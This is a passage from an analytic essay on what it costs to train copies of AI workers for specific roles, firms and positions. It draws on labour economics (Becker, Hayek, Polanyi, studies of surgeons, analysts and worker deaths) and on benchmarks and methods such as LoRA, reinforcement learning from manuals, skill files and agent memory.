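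Reed wants to show that automated AI research inside a data centre won't quickly produce superintelligence, so he isn't writing about the price of labour. But if he is right, developers can't pay for all role training in advance, which is what defenders of cheap copies propose. Some of it has to happen in real workplaces, where beginners make mistakes with real customers. That could make T very large, but developers still wouldn't have to pay it for every copy, because if a thousand copies learn to negotiate supply contracts, the next million can start from what they know.

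### Knowledge that is local and knowledge that is unspoken

Reed also thinks some of the data needed for practice can't exist until people in a market have reacted to something, because nobody, including the customers, knows beforehand what they will do. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He prepares for weeks with strategy guides and a long document of plans, but five minutes in, the game looks almost nothing like what he planned for.

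Reed credits this point, with some hesitation, to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge about particular times and places, which is scattered among the people on the spot and can't be collected by a central planner. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full, and a course in shipping can't teach anyone which ships those are this week.

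Hugh-Jones relies instead on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. He notes that even mathematicians have tricks and rules of thumb besides their proofs, and that skilled manual work, sales and management involve far more tacit knowledge. He asks whether the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help an AI to become a good doctor, and how well such skills would carry over between town planners in Leeds and Bristol, or between traders at two hedge funds with different approaches. People spend years specialising, so he thinks we should probably expect the same of AI.

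Hayek's point about local knowledge and Polanyi's about unspoken knowledge affect the cost of copies differently. Much local knowledge is easy to write down, such as the fact that the furniture maker has two suppliers called Miller. Much unspoken knowledge is the same everywhere, such as how a soufflé looks when it is done. Unspoken knowledge is expensive for humans because every learner has to practise. Copies of an AI worker get the skill with the weights, so only one of them has to practise.

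| | The same everywhere | Different in each workplace |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to write down** | Tax law: one copy studies it and the rest share the result | The two Millers: each copy reads a file |
| **Hard to write down** | When a soufflé is done: one copy practises and the rest share the skill | What a particular boss finds exciting: each copy has to find out |

The case for expensive copies depends mostly on the bottom right of the table. It is hard to say what belongs there, as Hugh-Jones's planners show. Leeds and Bristol are under the same national planning law but have different local plans, which a copy could read quickly. A planner also knows which councillors will object to a block of flats and which residents' group to call before the meeting, and much of that is probably not written down. So whether the Bristol copy needs its own training depends on how much of a planner's value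 comes from knowing such things.

The evidence from human careers is weaker than Hugh-Jones suggests. A lawyer needs years of training to change roles and become a doctor, but a planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol stays in the same role and doesn't need another degree.

### What a video editor learns in six months

Patel gives the most detailed example of knowledge that is both local and unspoken. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show by tidying up transcripts, picking out clips to post and helping write essays. He gave them five out of ten, which he considered impressive, but it bothered him that they never got any better. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what excites him and what the audience responds to, and by thinking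 about how to improve their daily routines.

Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but no student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes get.

Models did learn something within a session. If Patel rejected the first few paragraphs of a draft and wrote his own, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but that learning was lost when the session ended. Summaries didn't fully solve the problem, because they could leave out important details. The programming tool Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because its summary omitted the reason for it. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, fewer than 25% of white-collar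 jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a person would.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Patel's particular tasks probably needed only simple fine-tuning and a bit of reinforcement learning, which nobody had yet turned into an easy product. He agreed that AIs were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from each experience, but thought these differences were a matter of degree and already shrinking. He also thought that other problems, such as general confusion, held the models back on most useful tasks.

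Greenblatt may well be right about tidying transcripts, which come up every week and resemble one another. For less frequent tasks, Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, has a good answer. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the laboratory's next small task. Every worker does a hundred things a day that depend on local context, and these tasks change from one day to the next. People are valuable partly because they can do such tasks without anyone having to build a training process for each one.

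Patel also considers the argument that it is more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have the model learn it again for every user. He agrees about web browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company. He sees support for this in AI companies paying to teach their models Excel, which they wouldn't need to do if they expected the models to learn on the job soon.

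That inference is doubtful, because a company could pay for the lessons just to have something to sell in the meantime. Patel put a similar question to Amodei in an interview, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, answered roughly that the lessons work and learning on the fly doesn't. The commentary also asks what use learning on the fly would be if the model resets every two months. Resets that frequent would make L two months in the formula for the cost of a filled position, so an employer would pay for position training six times a year unless the lessons could carry over to the next model.

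Patel nonetheless expects a real AGI to be much easier to bring into a firm than a human, and thinks today's models are hard to employ because they are not yet AGI. He says an AGI could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and acquire the skills of the AI workers already there. He quotes Byrnes's argument that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, and that an AGI could do whatever they do.

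However, the messages and files contain only what somebody wrote down, and a bakery with no other AI workers can't draw on their skills. The immigrants show that a capable newcomer can learn a strange workplace, but their employers pay for that learning with every hire. If an AGI needed as much of its colleagues' time to settle in as a skilled immigrant does, the employer would have to pay for that time again with every copy.

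Patel has since moved his dates earlier. In December 2025 he thought that learning on the job at a human level might take another five to ten years. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. A co-writer of AI 2027 had used much the same reasoning in a reply to the June 2025 essay, giving even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

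His view of what models lack has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems as generally capable as people. He still thinks that a worker has to learn the job, but he now expects AI that can learn jobs to arrive much sooner.

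### When the next copy needs its own lessons

The objection to cheap copies comes in three versions, which differ in who can share the lessons. Training may be necessary once per role, once per organisation, or once per position. The formula for the cost of a filled position can show all three if it gets one more term. Let F be the cost of teaching what every copy at a particular firm needs to know, and let m be the number of copies there that share it. The cost s then covers only what is special to one seat:

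**c = r + T/(nL) + F/(mL) + s/L**

Reed's missing records and the market in practice environments are reasons to think T is large. Hugh-Jones's two hedge funds are a reason to think F is large, and Patel's editors are a reason to think s is large.

Some invented numbers show how much the version matters. Suppose T is $10 million, split among 10,000 copies at $1,000 each, F is $20,000, and s is $3,000. At the furniture maker, where fifty copies share F, training each copy costs $1,000 + $400 + $3,000 = $4,400. At a bakery with one AI accountant, it costs $1,000 + $20,000 + $3,000 = $24,000. A bakery probably has less to teach, which would narrow the gap, but a small employer could still pay several times as much per worker for the same AGI.

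The claim that each role needs training implies only that T is above zero. Each copy needs its own training only if the positions differ and the difference is worth teaching. An employer can always use a copy trained for a similar position, skip the extra training and accept the errors, which cost d per year. Skipping the training is cheaper if d is less than s/L, so a position adds the smaller of d and s/L to the yearly cost of its worker.

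This rules out many of the differences between workplaces as reasons for separate training. Suppose the bakery's owner likes invoices in an unusual order, and a copy that ignores this wastes $200 of the owner's time a year. Nobody would spend $3,000 on lessons to prevent that. Confusing the two Millers could cost much more, but one line in a file prevents it. A position is expensive to fill only if ignorance both does a lot of damage and takes a lot of teaching to fix. The video editor's job seems to meet both conditions, since Patel kept hiring a human for it, and the town planner's job might too.

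Sometimes L is so short that training and work are hard to tell apart. Hayek's shipper has to find out about new ships all the time, and what he knows about one of them is worthless once it sails. No snapshot could include that knowledge, but finding it out is the shipper's job, so it would be odd to call it a training cost. Byrnes made a similar point when he told his critic that every job that is hard to automate involves learning new things as you go. If a copy can do that learning by itself, the cost belongs in r. If it has to keep asking a person, the employer keeps paying for that person's time for as long as the copy does the job.

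## How much of a job can be learned only on the spot

The first disagreement about whether copies will be cheap is over F and s, the costs of teaching a worker things that no other employer can use. Nobody has measured these costs for an AGI. Economists have studied them in human workers since the 1960s, because employers pay to train workers who then leave.

### General and firm-specific training

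In a 1962 article, the economist Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of on-the-job training. General training, such as a course in double-entry bookkeeping, makes a worker more productive at many employers. Firm-specific training, such as learning about the people a firm deals with, raises a worker's productivity more at the firm that provides it than anywhere else.

The distinction affects who pays for training. If the furniture maker teaches its accountant bookkeeping, other firms will offer her more money, so the furniture maker has to raise her wage or lose her. Either way it can't recover the cost, so it will teach her only if she pays, usually by accepting low wages while she learns. Knowing about the two Millers doesn't improve her offers from other firms, so the furniture maker can pay for her to learn that and keep some of the benefit. It loses the investment if she quits, which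 gives it a reason to share the benefit with her.

For copyable workers, Becker's general training is role training, which costs T once. His specific training includes both F and s. Becker didn't need to separate them, because fifty human accountants who need the same lesson about the firm must each be taught it.

People who lose their jobs earn less for years afterward, and economists have often taken this as support for Becker's idea, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2017). But Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, note that the losses also fit a simpler explanation, that the old employer paid more than the going rate. How well people work after a move is more informative than what they earn.

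### Surgeons with more than one hospital

People who change jobs also get older and more experienced, so it is hard to tell how the move itself affected their performance. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals in the same few months. Their records covered every coronary bypass patient in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, with more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. The surgeons usually worked as contractors, while each hospital employed its own nurses and technicians.

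Huckman and Pisano estimated how a patient's risk of dying in hospital depended on how many bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, adjusting for how ill the patient was. They counted operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. A one standard deviation increase in practice at the same hospital went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, almost a fifth of the 1.8% risk their model predicted for an average case. A one standard deviation increase in practice at other hospitals went with a fall of 0.01 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

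That result concerns only the benefit of *extra* practice, so it is less discouraging for moving skill between workplaces than it looks. A heart surgeon has up to seven years of specialist training after medical school and takes it to every hospital. Huckman and Pisano also calculated the effect of a surgeon moving all their work to their main hospital instead of splitting it between hospitals. Starting from a typical death rate of 3.00%, the rate would fall to 2.92% if the surgeon already did nine-tenths of the work there, and to 2.68% if the split was 60/40. If every such surgeon in Pennsylvania did this, about 12 fewer patients would die each year, out of 598.

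So a surgeon who only partly knows a hospital performs almost as well as one who knows it well. In the formula, d, the yearly cost of errors by a worker who lacks local knowledge, is small compared with the benefit of role training, though it still matters when the errors kill people.

Some of the effect may not be knowledge. A surgeon who brings in many patients may get the hospital's best nurses and anaesthetists. When Huckman and Pisano added a measure of this influence, practice at the same hospital still seemed to matter more than practice elsewhere, but the evidence for a difference became much weaker. Their published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), has the same main finding. In a passage from it quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), they offer preliminary evidence that surgeons do better where they know the hospital's "assets", which in this research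 include both staff and equipment. Experienced surgical teams can often operate with hardly a word between them, a skill that seems hard to teach a newcomer from a manual.

### Analysts who change banks

Wall Street analysts study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. They don't need special facilities such as an operating theatre, so their knowledge might seem to be all they need to take to a new firm. Boris Groysberg, who has studied these analysts, describes in IESE Insight a common belief that a star at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley "without missing a beat".

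Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, checked this with data on analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and were still doing worse five years later. In the journal version, the decline was largest among stars who went to a weaker firm or moved alone. Those who moved between firms of equal capability did worse for only two years. Stars who joined a better firm, or who brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

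Moving to a better firm apparently hurt the stars less than moving to an equal one, even though both moves meant learning a new firm's ways. Either the better firm's resources made up for the lost local knowledge, or much of what the stars had lost was resources rather than knowledge. An AI analyst copied from a strong bank to a weak one would also lose the strong bank's data and contacts, and more training wouldn't bring them back.

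The result for teams supports Patel's proposal to copy whole groups of workers who already know each other. The support is limited, because analysts who can persuade colleagues to follow them may differ from other analysts in many ways.

### When a worker dies

Jäger and colleagues looked at the same problem from the employer's side. If a firm could easily hire a substitute for anyone, losing one worker shouldn't change how much the others are worth to it. People usually leave for reasons connected with the firm, so the researchers studied sudden deaths. They used German social security records to find about 34,000 small firms that had lost a worker this way, and compared them with similar firms where nobody had died. They left out workers who had had a long illness or hospital stay in the previous five years.

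The surviving colleagues' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year. Over five years, they together earned about €4,241 extra per death, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. The gains went mainly to colleagues in the same occupation, who could best replace the dead worker. When a manager or specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work had depended on that person.

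Jäger and colleagues then built a model of a firm that sets wages and hires, and calculated that replacing a worker would have to cost between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary to produce these changes in pay. At the average earnings in their sample, about €27,000, that is roughly €17,500 to €75,000, far above the one month's pay that surveys of employers typically find.

Local knowledge accounts for only part of this cost, and the study can't show how large a part. The estimates also include the cost of finding and hiring a replacement and of paying colleagues to stay. Replacing a worker who died also cost more where few local people did the same job, and that scarcity disappears once anyone can copy a trained worker.

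A firm that uses copies would also rarely be in this position. If an AI accountant's computer fails, the furniture maker can load its saved notes on another machine and still have an accountant that knows both Millers. The firm would pay for local knowledge when it first fills the job and again when the knowledge goes out of date, whereas an employer of humans pays every time somebody quits, retires or dies. The German figures therefore probably overstate s.

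### Maintainers and outsiders

Software offers a more direct comparison, because a newcomer and someone who knows the code can attempt the same task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this comparison on a small scale for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It took real problems from one of its own code repositories and timed both the repository's maintainers and outside contractors. On the four tasks with times for both groups, the maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors took 356. The contractors also did worse work, and the maintainers would have accepted only two of their four solutions without changes.

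Not all of the tenfold difference came from local knowledge. Some contractors had to look up DVC, a widely used tool for managing data, or remind themselves what bootstrapping, a standard statistical method, is. An AI model's general training would already cover both. The contractors were also doing their first tasks in this code, and nobody measured how fast they would have caught up. If it took them a week, the lost time would be small compared with years of work.

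METR also gave the tasks to three AI models of the time. Their success rates were roughly in line with the contractors' times and much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase. They failed all 30 attempts at one task, writing simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes. Those models are now about two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones cope. But it does show that a worker can have the general knowledge and still perform like an outsider.

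A code change can also work and still be rejected. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests in a well-known set of programming problems from open-source projects. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human newcomer would have.

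*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, tests newer models against maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task, and wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as blocking scores zero. Many criteria concern things the instructions leave out, such as reusing the project's existing code and following its conventions. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, a thorough agent fixes both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

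These scores show that current models often miss requirements a good colleague would notice, but not how much the models lose by being new to a project. Measuring that would require the score of an otherwise equal worker who knew the project. The maintainers had missed things too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. The thoroughness criteria include only what an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the code, so they test whether a model uses this written record, not what it can do without one.

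Open-source tests may also overstate how well models work on unfamiliar projects, because the models have often read the test projects during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, removes that advantage by using 65 tasks made from the company's private code. Each agent had three attempts at each task. The best agent, which combined Claude Opus 5 with Snowflake's own software, solved 62 of the tasks at least once. This is the best evidence here that a copy can start work in an unfamiliar firm without months of settling in.

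However, it applies to tasks that were already well described. Snowflake screened out changes whose tests required more than a description could specify, and people checked every task. The agents could also use instructions that Snowflake keeps for them in its code, which are a form of firm-level training the company had already paid for.

### How many workers share a job

Whether local lessons are expensive depends partly on how many workers can share them, a number that official statistics let us estimate roughly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 155.5 million American jobs in about 830 occupations, excluding the self-employed and most farm work. The federal *Standard Occupational Classification* groups occupations at several levels of detail. The last column below divides the $10 million of role training assumed earlier by the average number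 of jobs per group at each level.

| Level of detail | Number of groups | Average jobs per group | Training cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major groups | 22 | 7.1 million | $1.40 |
| Minor groups | 98 | 1.6 million | $6 |
| Broad occupations | 459 | 340,000 | $30 |
| Detailed occupations | 830 | 187,000 | $53 |
| Occupations within one industry | up to 340,000 | at least 460 | up to $22,000 |

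The bottom row multiplies 830 occupations by the bureau's roughly 410 industries. Many of these combinations don't exist (few banks employ carpenters, for example), so the real average is higher than 460. A developer also wouldn't spend another $10 million to turn an AI accountant into a shipping accountant.

The training cost per worker varies widely between occupations. There are 3.4 million registered nurses but only 5,030 gambling managers, and $10 million spread over the gambling managers comes to about $2,000 each. That is still modest for a worker who will be useful for years. Even 830 separate courses of training wouldn't make skilled labour expensive, so anyone who argues that the variety of roles would do so has to divide them much more finely than the government does.

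The Census Bureau (2026) counts 5.53 million firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2022, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *United States 2025 State Profile* (2025) puts employment in small businesses at 62.3 million that year. That is an average of about 11 workers per firm, and they do several different jobs. So m, the number of copies that can share what a firm teaches, would often be one or two.

Many of these firms don't employ specialists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists about 1.4 million accountants and auditors, while the Census Bureau counted about 5.9 million firms with employees in 2021. Even if every accountant worked for a different firm, three-quarters of firms would have none. If copies became so cheap that every firm wanted its own accountant, most of the new positions would be at firms where no accountant had ever worked or left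 notes.

### What the archive leaves out

Human newcomers learn slowly partly because they read slowly. Snowflake's main repository has 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. At ten words a line, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost six years to read it all. A thousand copies of an AI could split it into shares the length of two novels and finish the same day, but each copy would know only a summary of what the others had read.

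Software can also work out some things that nobody wrote down, such as the fact that the furniture maker's warehouse enters returns a week late. A copy could discover this by comparing the dates on the delivery notes with the dates in the stock system. A human accountant could do that too, but she doesn't have time to compare every date in the firm's records on the chance of finding something.

The archive shows engineers' habits more clearly than their reasons. It records what they did, but often not why, or what they considered and rejected. Snowflake says its code changes "rarely carry a written explanation", so judging one means reading the change and its tests. A copy may then propose something that its colleagues gave up on two years ago, and somebody will have to explain why they did.

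The surgeons' familiarity with their teams may never have been recorded. A copy would have to acquire it by working with those teams. METR's researchers thought an AI that could complete month-long tasks might pick up context the way a human employee does, since new hires start to become useful after about a month. If so, a copy could learn on the job, but it would still need its colleagues' help during that month.

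A firm can reduce how much its agents must learn on the job by writing more down, as Snowflake does. Snowflake's engineers merged 13,965 changes in one month, so a page of good instructions there may be useful thousands of times. A bakery owner would have to write such a page for just one copy of the AI.

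## How a copy can be taught a role, and at what cost

The simplest way to fit a general model to one job is to give it a page of instructions. A developer can also retrain the model's weights, add a small file of extra weights, let the model practise in a simulated workplace, or connect it to a memory that it updates as it works. These methods differ mostly in what people have to supply.

| Method | What changes | What people supply | How long the lesson lasts | Can many roles share one set of weights? |
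|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Many examples of good work | Until more training overwrites it or a new model replaces this one | No |
| Add-on weights | A small file beside the original weights | Examples, or graded practice | As long as the original model stays in use | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Every weight, or an add-on | Tasks, software to practise on, a way to grade | Same as for the weights it changes | Only with an add-on |
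| Written instructions | The context | A file by somebody who knows the job | Until the job changes | Yes |
| Stored memory | Notes saved after each task | Feedback on finished work | Until the notes go out of date | Yes |

### Retraining every weight

Full fine-tuning needs many examples from one job. For a payroll accountant, these could be old timesheets paired with the entries experienced accountants made from them.

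The computing is cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Take a model with a trillion weights and ten million tokens of examples, or about 7.5 million words:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for running copies, this training takes 42 chip-hours and costs $125 at $3 per chip-hour. The examples may already be in a firm's files, but they cost $450,000 if accountants have to write them at 1,000 words and $60 an hour.

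Each role also needs its own complete set of weights in memory. A model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A hundred roles would need 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 H100s. This is a real expense for a role with only three copies, but it hardly matters for a role like accounting, which would have enough copies to fill whole machines anyway.

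Fine-tuning can also damage what the model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the same weights hold all of a model's knowledge, so adjusting them to teach it something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. People forget too, but gradually. An accountant who learns a new payroll system doesn't lose the ability to read a balance sheet.

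*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI agents learn from experience, lists ways researchers have tried to preserve earlier skills during new training. Some mix old examples into the new training, a method called replay. Others limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, or leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of new ones.

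### A small file beside the big one

A common way to leave the original weights alone is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A network holds its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Let W be one of them, with u rows and v columns. LoRA doesn't change W. It trains two thin matrices, B with u rows and k columns, and A with k rows and v columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the computer can add it on:

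**W′ = W + (α/k)BA**

Here k is the rank, and α scales the addition. LoRA adjusts only k(u + v) weights, instead of the uv weights that training W directly would adjust.

If u and v are both 4,096 and k is 16, W has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B together have 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 1/128 as many. If the model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers and a developer adapts three such matrices in each layer, the add-on has 12.6 million weights, or 0.18% of the model, and takes up 25 megabytes. Add-ons for a hundred roles then take up 2.5 gigabytes and the shared model takes up 14 gigabytes, so they all fit easily on a single H100.

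The roles can also run at the same time on the same machine. For an input x, the machine computes Wx + (α/k)B(Ax). The weights W are the same for every role, so the machine can compute Wx for a payroll accountant's inputs and a complaints handler's inputs together, then add each role's small correction, (α/k)B(Ax).

Training the add-on also takes less memory than full fine-tuning. Common methods store about 16 bytes for every weight they adjust, so fully fine-tuning this model takes 112 gigabytes, more than a single H100 can hold. The add-on takes 0.2 gigabytes on top of the frozen model, plus some working space.

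The low rank that produces the saving also limits what the add-on can teach. At rank 16, it can alter a matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, which may be enough for a firm's house style but too few for a subject the model never learned. An add-on also works only with the model that the developer trained it for, so L for this kind of lesson is at most the time that model stays in use.

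### Practice with a manual

Training on examples requires somebody to have done the work already. Reinforcement learning instead requires tasks to practise on and a way to grade the attempts.

In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) measured what it takes to train an agent to use an unfamiliar computer program. Their system, MAGE, trains agents that look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard as a person would. GPT-5.4, a general language model, turns sections of the program's manual into practice tasks with step-by-step plans, an average of about 142 per program. The agent tries each task several times, and GPT-5.4 judges whether each attempt succeeded by looking at its last five screenshots.

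The training compares attempts at the same task. It gives an attempt with reward R the score

(R − average reward for the task) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards for the task).

A positive score makes the actions in that attempt more likely next time, and a negative score makes them less likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the agent learns nothing from the task. The plans are partly meant to prevent this by helping an inexperienced agent sometimes succeed.

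Yoon and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA add-on for an agent with 7 billion weights. Averaged over five programs, the training took 46.6 hours on three H100s and cost $37.83 in GPT-5.4 fees. The agent's attempts took 36.7 of those hours, and changing the weights took the other 9.9. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips cost about $420, which brings the total to about $460.

The agent's success rate on the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc rose from 14.5% to 34.0%. Much of the gain came from reading the manual while doing the tasks. An untrained agent given a plan based on the relevant pages succeeded 25.5% of the time, while a trained agent without a plan succeeded 14.9% of the time, though each of these two figures comes from a single run. So the agent seems to have learned mainly how to follow plans made from the manual, and it still needs the manual after training.

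General ability mattered more than these lessons. With MAGE, the small agent solved 47.3% of the test tasks across five programs, up from 36.8%. An agent with 32 billion weights solved 66.2% without MAGE, though its developers may have trained it on the same programs. Yoon and colleagues also tested the small agent on Slack, a workplace messaging program that several common tests of such agents leave out. MAGE raised its success rate there from 26.7% to 49.3%.

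One program is only a small part of a role. If a payroll accountant uses a dozen programs, lessons for all of them would cost about $5,500 at this price, far below the $10 million assumed earlier for T. But these lessons don't teach the agent payroll, because it still fails two-thirds of its spreadsheet tasks.

Many jobs also don't allow this much practice. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, as well as check the results. That is easy with code, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of Slack, Gmail and other common programs, but this takes a lot of labour, according to the essay.

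Long tasks are even harder to teach. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a 2025 Second Thoughts blog post, estimates that a model gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt: whether it succeeded. A month-long project therefore yields about one bit a month. Running many attempts at once helps only if the developer can simulate the whole project, including the people in it.

### Writing the job down

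Instructions in a file avoid all this, because the model can use them straight away. AI companies now use the word "skill" for such a file and any scripts, templates or examples that go with it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as a way to give models a specialist's procedures without fine-tuning, which the paper calls expensive and harmful to general ability.

Li and colleagues tested 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work, and a program checked every answer. Each skill had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems and could not give the answer to the task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. By field, the gain ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics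 to 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues think skills help most where the original training covered the specialist procedures poorly.

Comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Skills made 13 of the 87 tasks harder, in some cases because the skill file prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. So to teach an AI worker well, a firm needs someone to select what matters from everything it has written down.

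Each worker also has to get the right file. *SkillsBench* gave the agent the relevant skills along with its task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made finding the skills harder in stages, until agents had to search a collection of 34,000. Performance fell substantially even while the right skills were still available.

Models wrote poor skills when they had not yet tried the job. Li and colleagues had three of their combinations write their own skills and then use them, and pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, and sometimes the file contained errors stated as fact. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports a smaller loss of 1.3 points in an earlier version of the test.

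Models write much better skills when they can revise them. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model write a skill, attempt the task, see whether it had passed and rewrite the skill, up to five times. A second model recorded which instructions the first had followed in each attempt, because a wrong instruction needs correcting, while an ignored one may only need clearer wording. GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without a skill, 90 with its first drafts and 143 with revised skills. Two other models made similar gains.

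Some of that is luck, because each failed task got several more chances. On the 87 tasks from *SkillsBench*, GPT-5.5 solved 35 with its first drafts and 59 after revision. When Tan and colleagues ran the first drafts five more times, at least one run succeeded on 48 tasks, so extra chances could account for about half of the gain. The rest looks like real improvement, and most of the repaired skills worked again when the researchers reran them, though only on the tasks they had been written for. Every revision also depended on a test of whether the work was right.

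A skill costs little to use. The median instruction file has about 1,200 tokens, so reading it once costs 0.6 cents at an assumed $5 per million tokens. An agent that takes 30 steps and rereads the file at each one spends 18 cents. Writing the file costs $480 if it takes an expert eight hours at $60 an hour. The agent would have to do about 2,700 of these 30-step tasks before reading the file cost as much as writing it, or 80,000 if it read the file only once per task.

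Models can also write programs for themselves. In *EGL-SCA*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to solve problems about networks, such as finding the shortest route between two points from a description in words. After each failure, their system worked out whether the model had misread the problem, chosen the wrong tool or used a faulty one, and changed only the part at fault. Training took 18 hours and produced 27 reusable tools. It used 6.73 million tokens, or about 249,000 per tool, so each tool would cost about 25 cents at an assumed $1 per million tokens. With the tools, the model solved 92.0% of the test problems, compared with 38.0% for a version trained without them.

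A tool like this is an ordinary program, so it costs almost nothing to run and later training doesn't overwrite it. But the researchers checked the answers with a program they already had, which could solve every kind of practice problem. Few employers could supply such a program for a complaints handler's work.

### Notes from experience

A memory system lets an agent write its own instructions as it works. After each task, the agent saves a short note about what went right or wrong, and it searches these notes when a similar task comes up.

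*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested an agent with a memory on 97 customer requests at an imaginary bank, with another model playing the customers. The agent could always search about 700 documents of bank policy. It went through all the requests four times, and after a failure it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Across the four rounds, Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory and 17.0% with it. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24.8% of the time without memory and 39.7% with it. With memory, Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 requests in the first round and 48 in the last.

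When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, without the correct actions, it reached 10.3%. So most of its improvement depended on being given the right answer. The benchmark included the answers, but at a real bank a colleague would have to work them out, which adds to the time supervision takes.

The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Their agents met the same requests in every round, with some variation in the conversation, so the experiment measures learning about recurring problems, not new ones. That is a fair test of position training, since the furniture maker's two Millers send invoices every month. The agents didn't always retain the lessons, though. With corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success in the next round only 65% of the time, and Sonnet 83%.

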